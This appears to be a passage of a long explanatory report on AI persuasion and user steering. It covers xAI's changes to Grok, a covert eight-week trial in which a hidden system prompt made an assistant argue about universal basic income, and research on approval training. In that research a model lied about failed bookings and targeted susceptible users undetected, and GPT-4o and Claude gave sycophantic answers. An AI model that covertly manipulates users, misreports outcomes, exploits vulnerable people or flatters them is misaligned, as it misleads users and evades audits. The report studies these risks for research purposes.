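Musk says that rival chatbots lean left and that Grok is meant to correct this. He has a point about the rivals, since Timoneda cites a study that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. But another study found that models that lean left on questionnaires vote like moderates on real Swiss referendums. In Timoneda's own experiment, OpenAI's model gave strongly liberal users answers firmly in favour of abortion rights, while its answers to strongly conservative users averaged near the middle.

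Parts of Grok's prompt are also even-handed. The July 2025 version instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. The prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Grok has also often contradicted Musk, including on immigration and transgender issues.

The weakness of this defence is that several of xAI's changes followed complaints from Musk about particular answers. A company trying to remove bias would test its model on many questions and apply the same standard to answers that favour either side. Musk objected to Grok's statement about right-wing violence, although multiple studies supported it. Another time, when Grok called misinformation the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer was low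 fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns (WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025)).

### Whether users left or changed their minds

People were using Grok to decide what to believe. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand collected fact-checking requests that people on X made in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. *Fact-check?* (2026) gives their updated count as 1,555,275. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. The period covers all the incidents, but the totals don't show whether people used Grok less after any of them.

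Grok may also have displaced Community Notes, an independent check on X that lets volunteers write corrections that appear under misleading posts. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared activity in the three months after Grok joined X with a projection from the three months before, and found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than expected. Other things may have changed on X at the same time. But if people do ask Grok instead of consulting notes, a change to its prompt matters more.

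Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Grok's reputation may therefore limit how much it can persuade people who distrust Musk. *Fact-check?*, a study of 169,137 exchanges, also found that Grok's replies on X often reach only small audiences.

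No published study has measured whether xAI's changes to Grok altered what its users believe. Such a study would need to randomly assign users to different versions of Grok's prompt over the same period, but as far as anyone outside the company knows, xAI changed the prompt for everyone on X at once.

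## An assistant that argued covertly for eight weeks

In the summer of 2026, researchers at Columbia and Yale ran the kind of experiment that was missing for Grok. They built an assistant that argued against its users' opinions for eight weeks without telling them (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change. American politicians rarely discuss it, so many voters have no firm view. It also fits naturally into conversations about work and money. AI companies have some interest in UBI as a response to job losses, so one of them might plausibly promote it.

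### How the trial worked

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. The assistant resembled ChatGPT and could search the web and hold spoken conversations. Its home page had a "Daily Digest" of news. People who already used another assistant could ask that assistant for a "handoff document" about their preferences and upload the document to the new one. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to try the assistant on tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

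On August 4 they randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 people, they added a hidden instruction to the assistant's system prompt to argue against the view of UBI each person had given in earlier surveys. For the few with no opinion, the assistant argued a randomly chosen side. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but during the final survey they had one conversation about UBI with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

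The assistant had a hidden instruction to mention UBI in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, taxes, poverty or automation, and to add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this only once per conversation, and had to leave UBI out if no natural opening came up. A second AI model checked these additions and deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

### One percentage point against 21

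Among the 2,566 people who answered the final survey, the covert arguments moved opinions an estimated 0.034 SD towards the assistant's side. The 95% confidence interval is from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved opinions 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot measure. Eight weeks of covert argument would have shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, which is not statistically significant, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. Weekly surveys during the trial, which asked one question about universal basic income, showed no sign of an effect building up.

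Switching on X's ranking algorithm for about seven weeks moved political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, more than three times as much as the covert assistant did. But the algorithm changed what people saw on every subject, while the assistant added a few sentences about one policy, so this doesn't show that feeds are generally more influential than assistants.

### Why rarity explains only part of the small effect

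*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The covert assistant had trouble getting people to do either.

The assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw a mention. Some of the others saw a mention but little argument, because the assistant often acknowledged UBI's benefits when it was supposed to oppose it. The assistant argued its assigned side at least once with 44% of the group. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised that share by 51 percentage points. This is probably higher than 44% because people who had stopped using the assistant were also more likely to skip the survey.

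The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect. If the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never met an argument, then:

average effect = share reached × effect on those reached

0.034 = 0.51 × effect on those reached

Dividing 0.034 by 0.51, the share of people reached, gives about 0.067 SD. Velez and colleagues get 0.068 from unrounded figures, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. The adjusted estimate is roughly double the original, but still less than a fifth of the 0.36 SD from the open conversation.

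The effect on opinions was also no larger among people who were likely to encounter more arguments. To predict how often the assistant would find an opening to argue, the researchers replayed each person's conversations from before the trial with the covert prompt. The third of users with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third. Both averages are small, so this is weak evidence about what twenty such conversations would do.

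The arguments were also short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. Users in the covert conversations were probably thinking about something else, such as a household budget.

Some of the effect may also have worn off. The researchers asked people about the open conversation as soon as it ended, while some of the covert arguments were several weeks old by the final survey. The average effect was larger, at 0.099 SD, among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up UBI in the previous 24 hours. This is weak evidence of fading, because the assistant raised UBI in only about 11% of conversations with such an opening, so most of these people probably hadn't encountered an argument in that time. People who discuss money the day before a survey may also differ from everyone else.

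The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 participants, a single conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, its advanced option. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested models from four companies and also found Claude models the most persuasive. But only 28% of participants in the main trial ever used the advanced option.

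### How a news digest created openings

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of UBI, so the researchers changed the product. On September 9 they put an economics story at the top of everyone's Daily Digest. A week later the home page began suggesting economic and financial topics for conversation. By the end of the trial, three weeks after the first change, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention. At the earlier pace of about 32 newly exposed people a week, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

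Users of this platform seldom raised politics themselves. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, while about 0.7% concerned the approaching midterm elections. But an agent that sends a morning briefing doesn't have to wait for its user to raise a subject. If its operator wanted to promote UBI, the agent could lead with a story about layoffs and make its argument when the user replied. Agents such as Muse and Dots might therefore have opportunities to persuade that an ordinary chatbot lacks.

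That is an inference the trial did not test. All three groups got the same story and the same suggestions, so comparing them can't show whether the digest changed anyone's opinion. Extra openings also may not have achieved much, since users with more of them were no more persuaded. A direct test would randomly assign people to digests whose stories favoured or opposed UBI, and keep the rest of the assistant unchanged.

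An assistant can favour certain sources whenever it answers a question, and the same researchers had come closer to testing that in a pilot in July. For one group, whenever a user brought up social media, a hidden prompt told the assistant to argue that social media benefits mental health, to word its web searches to find evidence of benefits, and to feature those sources. For the other group, the assistant searched for evidence on both sides and gave a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant that week.

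The one-sided prompt moved opinions by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10 SD, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant. Belief that scientists agree social media is harmful recovered more slowly than most beliefs and was still about 0.1 SD weaker after eight weeks. This is worrying because people often use an assistant to find out what experts think.

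The pilot was not preregistered, and it can't separate the effect of the searches from the effect of the arguments. But its prompt was also hidden and had five times the effect of the UBI prompt, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why the main trial found such a small effect. The amount of conversation about the subject probably mattered more.

### When people agree to a persuasive conversation

Most experiments on AI persuasion resemble the open conversation about UBI. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

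Across the experiments, models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive but tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled persuaders, including world champion debaters. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. It still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. These results help explain the UBI trial, because 54 words leave room for only a few claims.

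AI also shifted opinions in experiments on elections. Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, which moved support by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, a bot arguing for the candidate a person liked less moved opinions by roughly 10 points (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so disclosure evidently doesn't prevent persuasion.

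Much of the effect fades in these experiments too. About a third of the shift remained after a month in the American election experiment, and between 36% and 42% remained in the 2025 British one. In the 2026 experiments, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later.

If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at similar rates, it would shrink from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD after a month and about 0.05 SD after ten months. This calculation is rough because the issues and countries differ, but it suggests that the ten-to-one ratio overstates the lasting difference between open and covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first, which would have helped settle this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

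### Whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive

Kate Crawford and the Cambridge researchers expected that intimate knowledge of users would make assistants much better at manipulation. Experiments so far support this only weakly.

The most precise estimate of the effect of personalisation comes from the 2025 British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and also trained models on data that included people's age, gender and politics. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to a baseline effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. By contrast, training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%.

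A smaller experiment left the benefit of personalisation uncertain. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 had 48.7% higher odds of moving people towards its side with this information than without it, but the confidence interval ran from −2.9% to +127.6%, which includes no effect. GPT-4 with the information had 81.2% higher odds than a human opponent, which had seemed to show a large benefit, but that figure combines the advantage of using GPT-4 with the advantage of personalisation.

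The original paper reported this second difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and revised the p-value to 0.07. The experiment is therefore consistent with either a large benefit from personalisation or no benefit.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had their models tailor arguments to each person's stated preferences. According to third-party notes on the paper, removing the tailoring made no significant difference, while removing facts cut persuasion by more than half. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Two of the other experiments can't isolate the effect of tailoring,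 because the 2026 contest with debaters compared AI with people and the UBI trial let users in every group bring their handoff documents.

Some evidence points the other way. In 2024, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological traits could influence their attitudes and intentions. Those experiments covered marketing and health as well as politics, and tailoring may do more to influence which phone people choose than how they view immigration.

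All of these models had far less information about people than an agent with access to years of email would have. Using a model for longer may also have an effect of its own. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a model for advice on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close to them the model seemed more than personalisation did. The study did not measure political persuasion.

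Personal data might also help an agent choose when to raise a subject. Someone who has just received a redundancy notice by email is presumably more interested in UBI that afternoon than usual. None of these experiments tested that use of the data.

### What might make the effect larger or smaller

Covert persuasion was probably easier in the UBI trial than it would be in ordinary life. People usually hold much firmer opinions about abortion or a presidential candidate than about UBI. The researchers also paid participants to hold ten conversations a week, and then changed the digest to create more openings for persuasion.

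Other features of the trial limited the effect. The prompt allowed only a sentence or two, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade. If such training had increased the covert effect by 51%, the most it achieved in the British experiments, the effect would still have been only about 0.05 SD. The main trial also did not use biased sources, which might have had a larger effect. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks before the covert arguments began, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information.

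A company that pushed harder would also risk putting off its users. People in the covert group felt slightly more strongly than those with the ordinary assistant that it was biased and was trying to persuade them, by 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also less inclined to keep using it, by 0.14 points. Velez and colleagues argue that this commercial risk limits covert persuasion. That is plausible, but the effects in the trial were small. The covert group trusted and used the assistant about as much as everyone else, and people would find it harder to leave an assistant they had relied on for years.

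The trial also covered only one issue. A company that wanted to move its users to the left or right could slant its assistant's answers on many subjects, which would give it far more opportunities to influence them. In one week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. But slanting all of those answers would also give outside auditors many more chances to notice.

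## How training on user approval can teach an assistant to steer

The assistant in the universal basic income trial argued with its users because researchers had told it to. Training could teach an assistant to influence its users without any such instruction, if it earns more approval from people whose tastes or opinions it has changed.

To build an assistant, developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The scores, called rewards, usually combine several things, such as correctness, safety and how much people like the answer. Some companies include reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up.

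A preference shift is a change that the system causes in what a user wants or believes. People also change their minds for other reasons, so the definition needs a comparison. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares how a person's preferences develop with the system to how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Any difference counts as influence, whether or not it is good for the person.

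### A ten-period example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent sends the resident a briefing about the train strike on ten mornings, and the resident's approval of each one is a number from 0 to 1. If all ten are balanced, each earns 0.6. If all ten blame the union, the first three earn 0.5 each because the resident finds them unfair. After those three, the resident blames the union too, and the remaining seven earn 0.9 each.

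balanced: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0

one-sided: (3 × 0.5) + (7 × 0.9) = 7.8

A system that maximises approval of only the next briefing sends the balanced one every morning, because it scores 0.6 and the one-sided one scores 0.5. A system that maximises the total over ten mornings sends the one-sided ones. The two plans tie at 2.4 over four mornings, so steering gives a higher total for any system that plans over five or more. If enough earlier users reacted as the resident did, training would favour the one-sided sequence, even if the system had no instruction to attack the union and no concept of persuasion.

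No one can tell from the scores whether the resident is better off. A course on railway finance that is dull for three mornings and absorbing once the resident knows the terms would get the same scores as the one-sided briefings, but most people would be glad to have taken the course.

Carroll and colleagues make this point with an example in which an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video −100 and, once converted, rates each later one +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. They note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable.

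This argument assumes that people's tastes move far enough. If approval of the one-sided briefings had risen only to 0.64, their total would have been just under 6.0, and steering would not have raised total approval. Eight weeks of covert argument had only a small effect, which is a reason to doubt that occasional remarks could shift tastes much, though ten slanted briefings in a row are a stronger treatment.

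### Why looking one step ahead may not prevent it

The short-sighted system in the example chose balance, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how a short horizon can fail as a safeguard. The paper considers a news recommender that its developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can do better by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable, which includes driving away those it predicts badly. A short-sighted learner normally ignores the option of changing its users because the benefit arrives later, and the paper calls such an incentive hidden.

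They trained several simulated learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner looked only one step ahead, but the selection favoured learners whose earlier choices had made their later task easier. In a simulated news service, this selection improved accuracy and also changed users' interests more. The effect appeared only in learners that were already above about 60% accuracy.

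Something similar could happen if a company tests several versions of an assistant and keeps the one whose users return most often. This would reward effects that last for days or weeks, even if the company trained every version on single answers.

Systems that plan ahead can find such strategies directly. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define "user tampering" as a recommender changing people's opinions to get more engagement from them later. They trained a recommender to suggest 30 articles in a row to simulated users, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article each time. The simulated users became more attached to their own side whenever they saw an article from the other side.

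With left-wing users, the trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to infer what they liked. It then sent them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. For the second half, it sent left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it could not polarise, got centrist articles.

The researchers built the polarising reaction into the simulation, so the result shows only that a recommender can find such a weakness if people have it. A much simpler method, which tried sources at random and then stuck with the most popular one, earned about as many clicks. The recommender kept learning to polarise people even though this gained it few or no extra clicks, which suggests that a company that noticed the behaviour might be able to avoid it without losing many clicks.

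Some feeds are already optimized for what users do later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender designed to keep users returning and active. Researchers are also developing ways to train assistants on the later effects of their replies. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026), an emotional-support model is rewarded based on how a simulated user is doing several turns after a reply. This is meant to help the user, but it requires a system to learn how its replies change people.

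### Models that learned to single out susceptible users

The best-known experiment on language models comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. They had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated each conversation with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

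In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it themselves, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with their opinions, however extreme. Other users described a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and approved when the model encouraged them. The model learned to do this within a few rounds of training.

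Real people mostly don't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the most approval because each group got the answer it preferred. The model identified the susceptible users from background information that hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. It also targeted them when the background did not describe them as gullible.

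Standard tests did not detect this. After training with a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible, the model's sycophancy and toxicity scores were no different from the original model's. An auditor who asked it a few hundred ordinary questions would probably have missed the problem.

The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed in conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant went from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

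The experiment used simulated users and models that are now very old, and nearly all the training looked only one or two steps ahead. Attempts to look up to ten steps ahead were too unstable to increase the harm. The experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to target users who reward bad answers, but not how many real people reward them.

### What real users reward

There is now some evidence from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its assistant using the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the team trained a separate model to predict which answers would get one. They then rewarded the assistant for predicted hearts as well as for helpfulness and safety.

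They tested the trained versions on randomly assigned users. A version that gave hearts a small weight in training received 9.7% more of them than the ordinary version, and one that gave them three times that weight received 28% more. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell, partly because people seldom send a heart to an assistant that refuses a request. When the researchers pushed this training too far, the model started ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

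That is harmless and rather silly, but the choice of signal matters more. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. So developers can train a system on reactions to single messages and still choose that signal because it is linked to long-term use. Han and colleagues did not look for targeting or changes in users' opinions.

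In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

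A company that trained on these ratings without correcting for this would reinforce some of the conversations it should worry about. Replacing user ratings with a model's didn't fully solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes still scored the riskier answer higher.

The researchers measured the potential for harm, and in most cases could not see what people did afterwards. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Some people may knowingly want an assistant to decide for them. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

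Time spent with a chatbot is no better as a measure of benefit. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also continued for over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations in the logs of people who used chatbots very heavily, and people who are already absorbed may invite such messages. But rewarding a system for longer conversations would not discourage it from sending them.

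Some real users reward answers that may harm them, and at least one large company has trained on such reactions, so the conditions that could teach an assistant to steer users exist outside simulations. But this evidence doesn't show that a deployed assistant has learned to pick out susceptible people, as the models in the 2024 experiment did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case of approval training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began rolling out on April 24, 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

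The update had combined several changes that looked good separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

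OpenAI's automated tests before the launch looked fine, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The New York Times later reported more about that trial. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the report, says that a version called "HH" did best because its users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. If so, OpenAI chose between versions in much the same way as the simulations in which Krueger found hidden incentives.

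OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the earlier model the next day. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let some users try updates early and explain each update's known limitations.

The incident shows that training on user approval can make an assistant sycophantic at scale without anyone intending it. OpenAI published no measurements of users' opinions before and after, so the incident isn't evidence that their preferences shifted. It also lasted only a few days, partly because the flattery was so obvious.

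In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This should reduce flattery that people get tired of, but it may do little to prevent less obvious steering. In the ten-morning example, the system that maximised long-term approval was the one that chose the one-sided briefings.

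### Changing what the system maximises

If people's preferences can change, a developer has to decide whose approval counts. The table shows three answers for the strike briefings, assuming that balanced briefings don't change the resident's tastes and that the resident, before any change in tastes, would never have rated a one-sided briefing above 0.5.

| Whose approval counts | Balanced | One-sided | What the system sends |
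|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's on each morning | 6.0 | 7.8 | One-sided |
| The resident's at the start | 6.0 | 5.0 | Balanced |
| The resident's at the end | 6.0 | 9.0 | One-sided |

Using approval at the end is the riskiest, because the system gets full credit for every briefing once it has won the resident over. Using approval at the start looks safest here, but if a resident began with a prejudice against the union and later wanted to drop it, the system would keep supplying hostile briefings because the resident liked them at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

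People can also be wrong about what they will enjoy later. In another of their examples, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that acted on his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Training a system to consider only short-term results removes some incentives to influence people but creates others. Clickbait gets an immediate click but annoys people later, so only a short-sighted system favours it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Short-sighted assistants would also be worse at tasks that take several steps. The booking assistant that lied and the flattering GPT-4o are further reasons to doubt that a short horizon is enough to prevent steering.

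Another approach is to limit the shift itself. Carroll and three co-authors proposed, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), to predict how a recommender would change its users before anyone deployed it, define which changes are safe, and penalise it for departing from them. In simulations, the penalised recommenders stayed much closer to the safe changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a budget for influence, with one limit on each step and another on the total:

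shift at each step ≤ step limit

sum of the shifts ≤ total budget

Each shift is the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and those under a baseline. In the strike example, a rule that capped the rise in approval of one-sided briefings at 0.1 would remove the incentive to steer. Approval of the later briefings would reach at most 0.6, no more than for balanced ones, so the system would never make up for the approval it lost on the first three mornings.

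It is hard to establish a baseline because nobody can observe what the resident would have thought without the assistant, and a model of the resident's earlier tastes soon goes out of date. In an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans, someone becomes interested in politics on their own, but a recommender relying on the old model keeps showing them too little of it. For an assistant, a company could randomly assign consenting users to a version with or without approval training and compare the two groups' opinions after several months. That would estimate the average shift, but a model that targeted 2% of users might barely affect the average.

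Developers could also rely more on paid raters, who judge answers meant to please someone else. Williams and colleagues expect raters to be harder to exploit because the model usually knows nothing about them as individuals, though they can still fall for answers that only look good.

### When changing someone's mind is legitimate

One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare is what users would want if they were well informed and had thought it over. Judging an assistant this way requires someone to decide which version of a person is the reflective one. Asking people later whether they are glad of the advice gives some information, and a few users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. But the advice may have changed the standards by which they judge it.

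The most cautious objective in the comparison lets a system act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without the system, judged by that version's own standards. For Bob, this rules out the conspiracy videos, since his original self objects to them. It might also rule out a good teacher or therapist, whose work partly involves changing what people want. All eight objectives either allow some undesirable influence or risk preventing the system from doing much.

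Krueger and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of removing the system's incentive to change people's preferences without giving it an incentive to preserve them, because people should be free to respond to good arguments and evidence. An assistant rewarded for keeping the resident's opinion of the strike unchanged would have a reason to hide the railway company's accounts if they might change that opinion.

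Developers still have to judge how a change in the resident's views came about. The resident might turn against the union after reading its pay claim alongside the company's accounts, or after reading ten briefings that left the accounts out. The measured shift and the resident's approval could be the same in both cases.

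## Assistants and close relationships: advice and the handling of messages

Suppose the resident has a brother who drives trains, and they argued about the strike over dinner. Afterwards the resident asks an assistant whether the brother was out of line. The resident could check what an assistant says about the strike against a newspaper, but only the brother can give another account of the dinner. The assistant has to judge the brother's behaviour from the resident's account alone, and its answer may affect whether the resident apologises.

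An assistant can also affect the relationship by handling messages. If the resident has an agent that reads texts and email, then when the brother writes the next morning, the agent may not mention his message, or may shorten it to one line and draft a reply. Researchers have studied advice far more than the sorting of messages.

### Advice based on one side's account

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and 12% of those conversations were about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all the guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. It often agreed that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because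 they asked it to.

Users argued back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% across subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where users argued back and 9% of the others. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship dilemmas in which users argued back. In a test where models continued real conversations that had already turned sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships. Anthropic can't say how much of this difference came from the new training, because other things had changed too. The results also depend on grading by another Claude model.

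Other companies' models show the same tendency. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts in which readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The Reddit readers were strangers, however, and a close friend might also have taken the writer's side.

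Cheng and colleagues tested how such answers affect people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four dilemmas and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model that did one or the other.

People who got the endorsing reply were less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the two imagined cases and 10% lower in the real one, where the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Their belief that they had been right was also stronger, by 25% in the live conversations. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who got disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got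 endorsement.

Participants who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated would therefore probably not solve this problem. The endorsing replies also mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their influence.

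These experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show whether endorsement made people less willing to apologise or disapproval made them more willing. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement. A later experiment suggests that disapproval accounted for some of the difference. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test with 1,099 people. Those who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. The test did not measure willingness to apologise, so both results can be right.

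### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

Ibrahim and colleagues' main work was five other preregistered studies with 3,075 participants in total. The researchers tested whether a sycophantic assistant changes how people feel about turning to friends and family.

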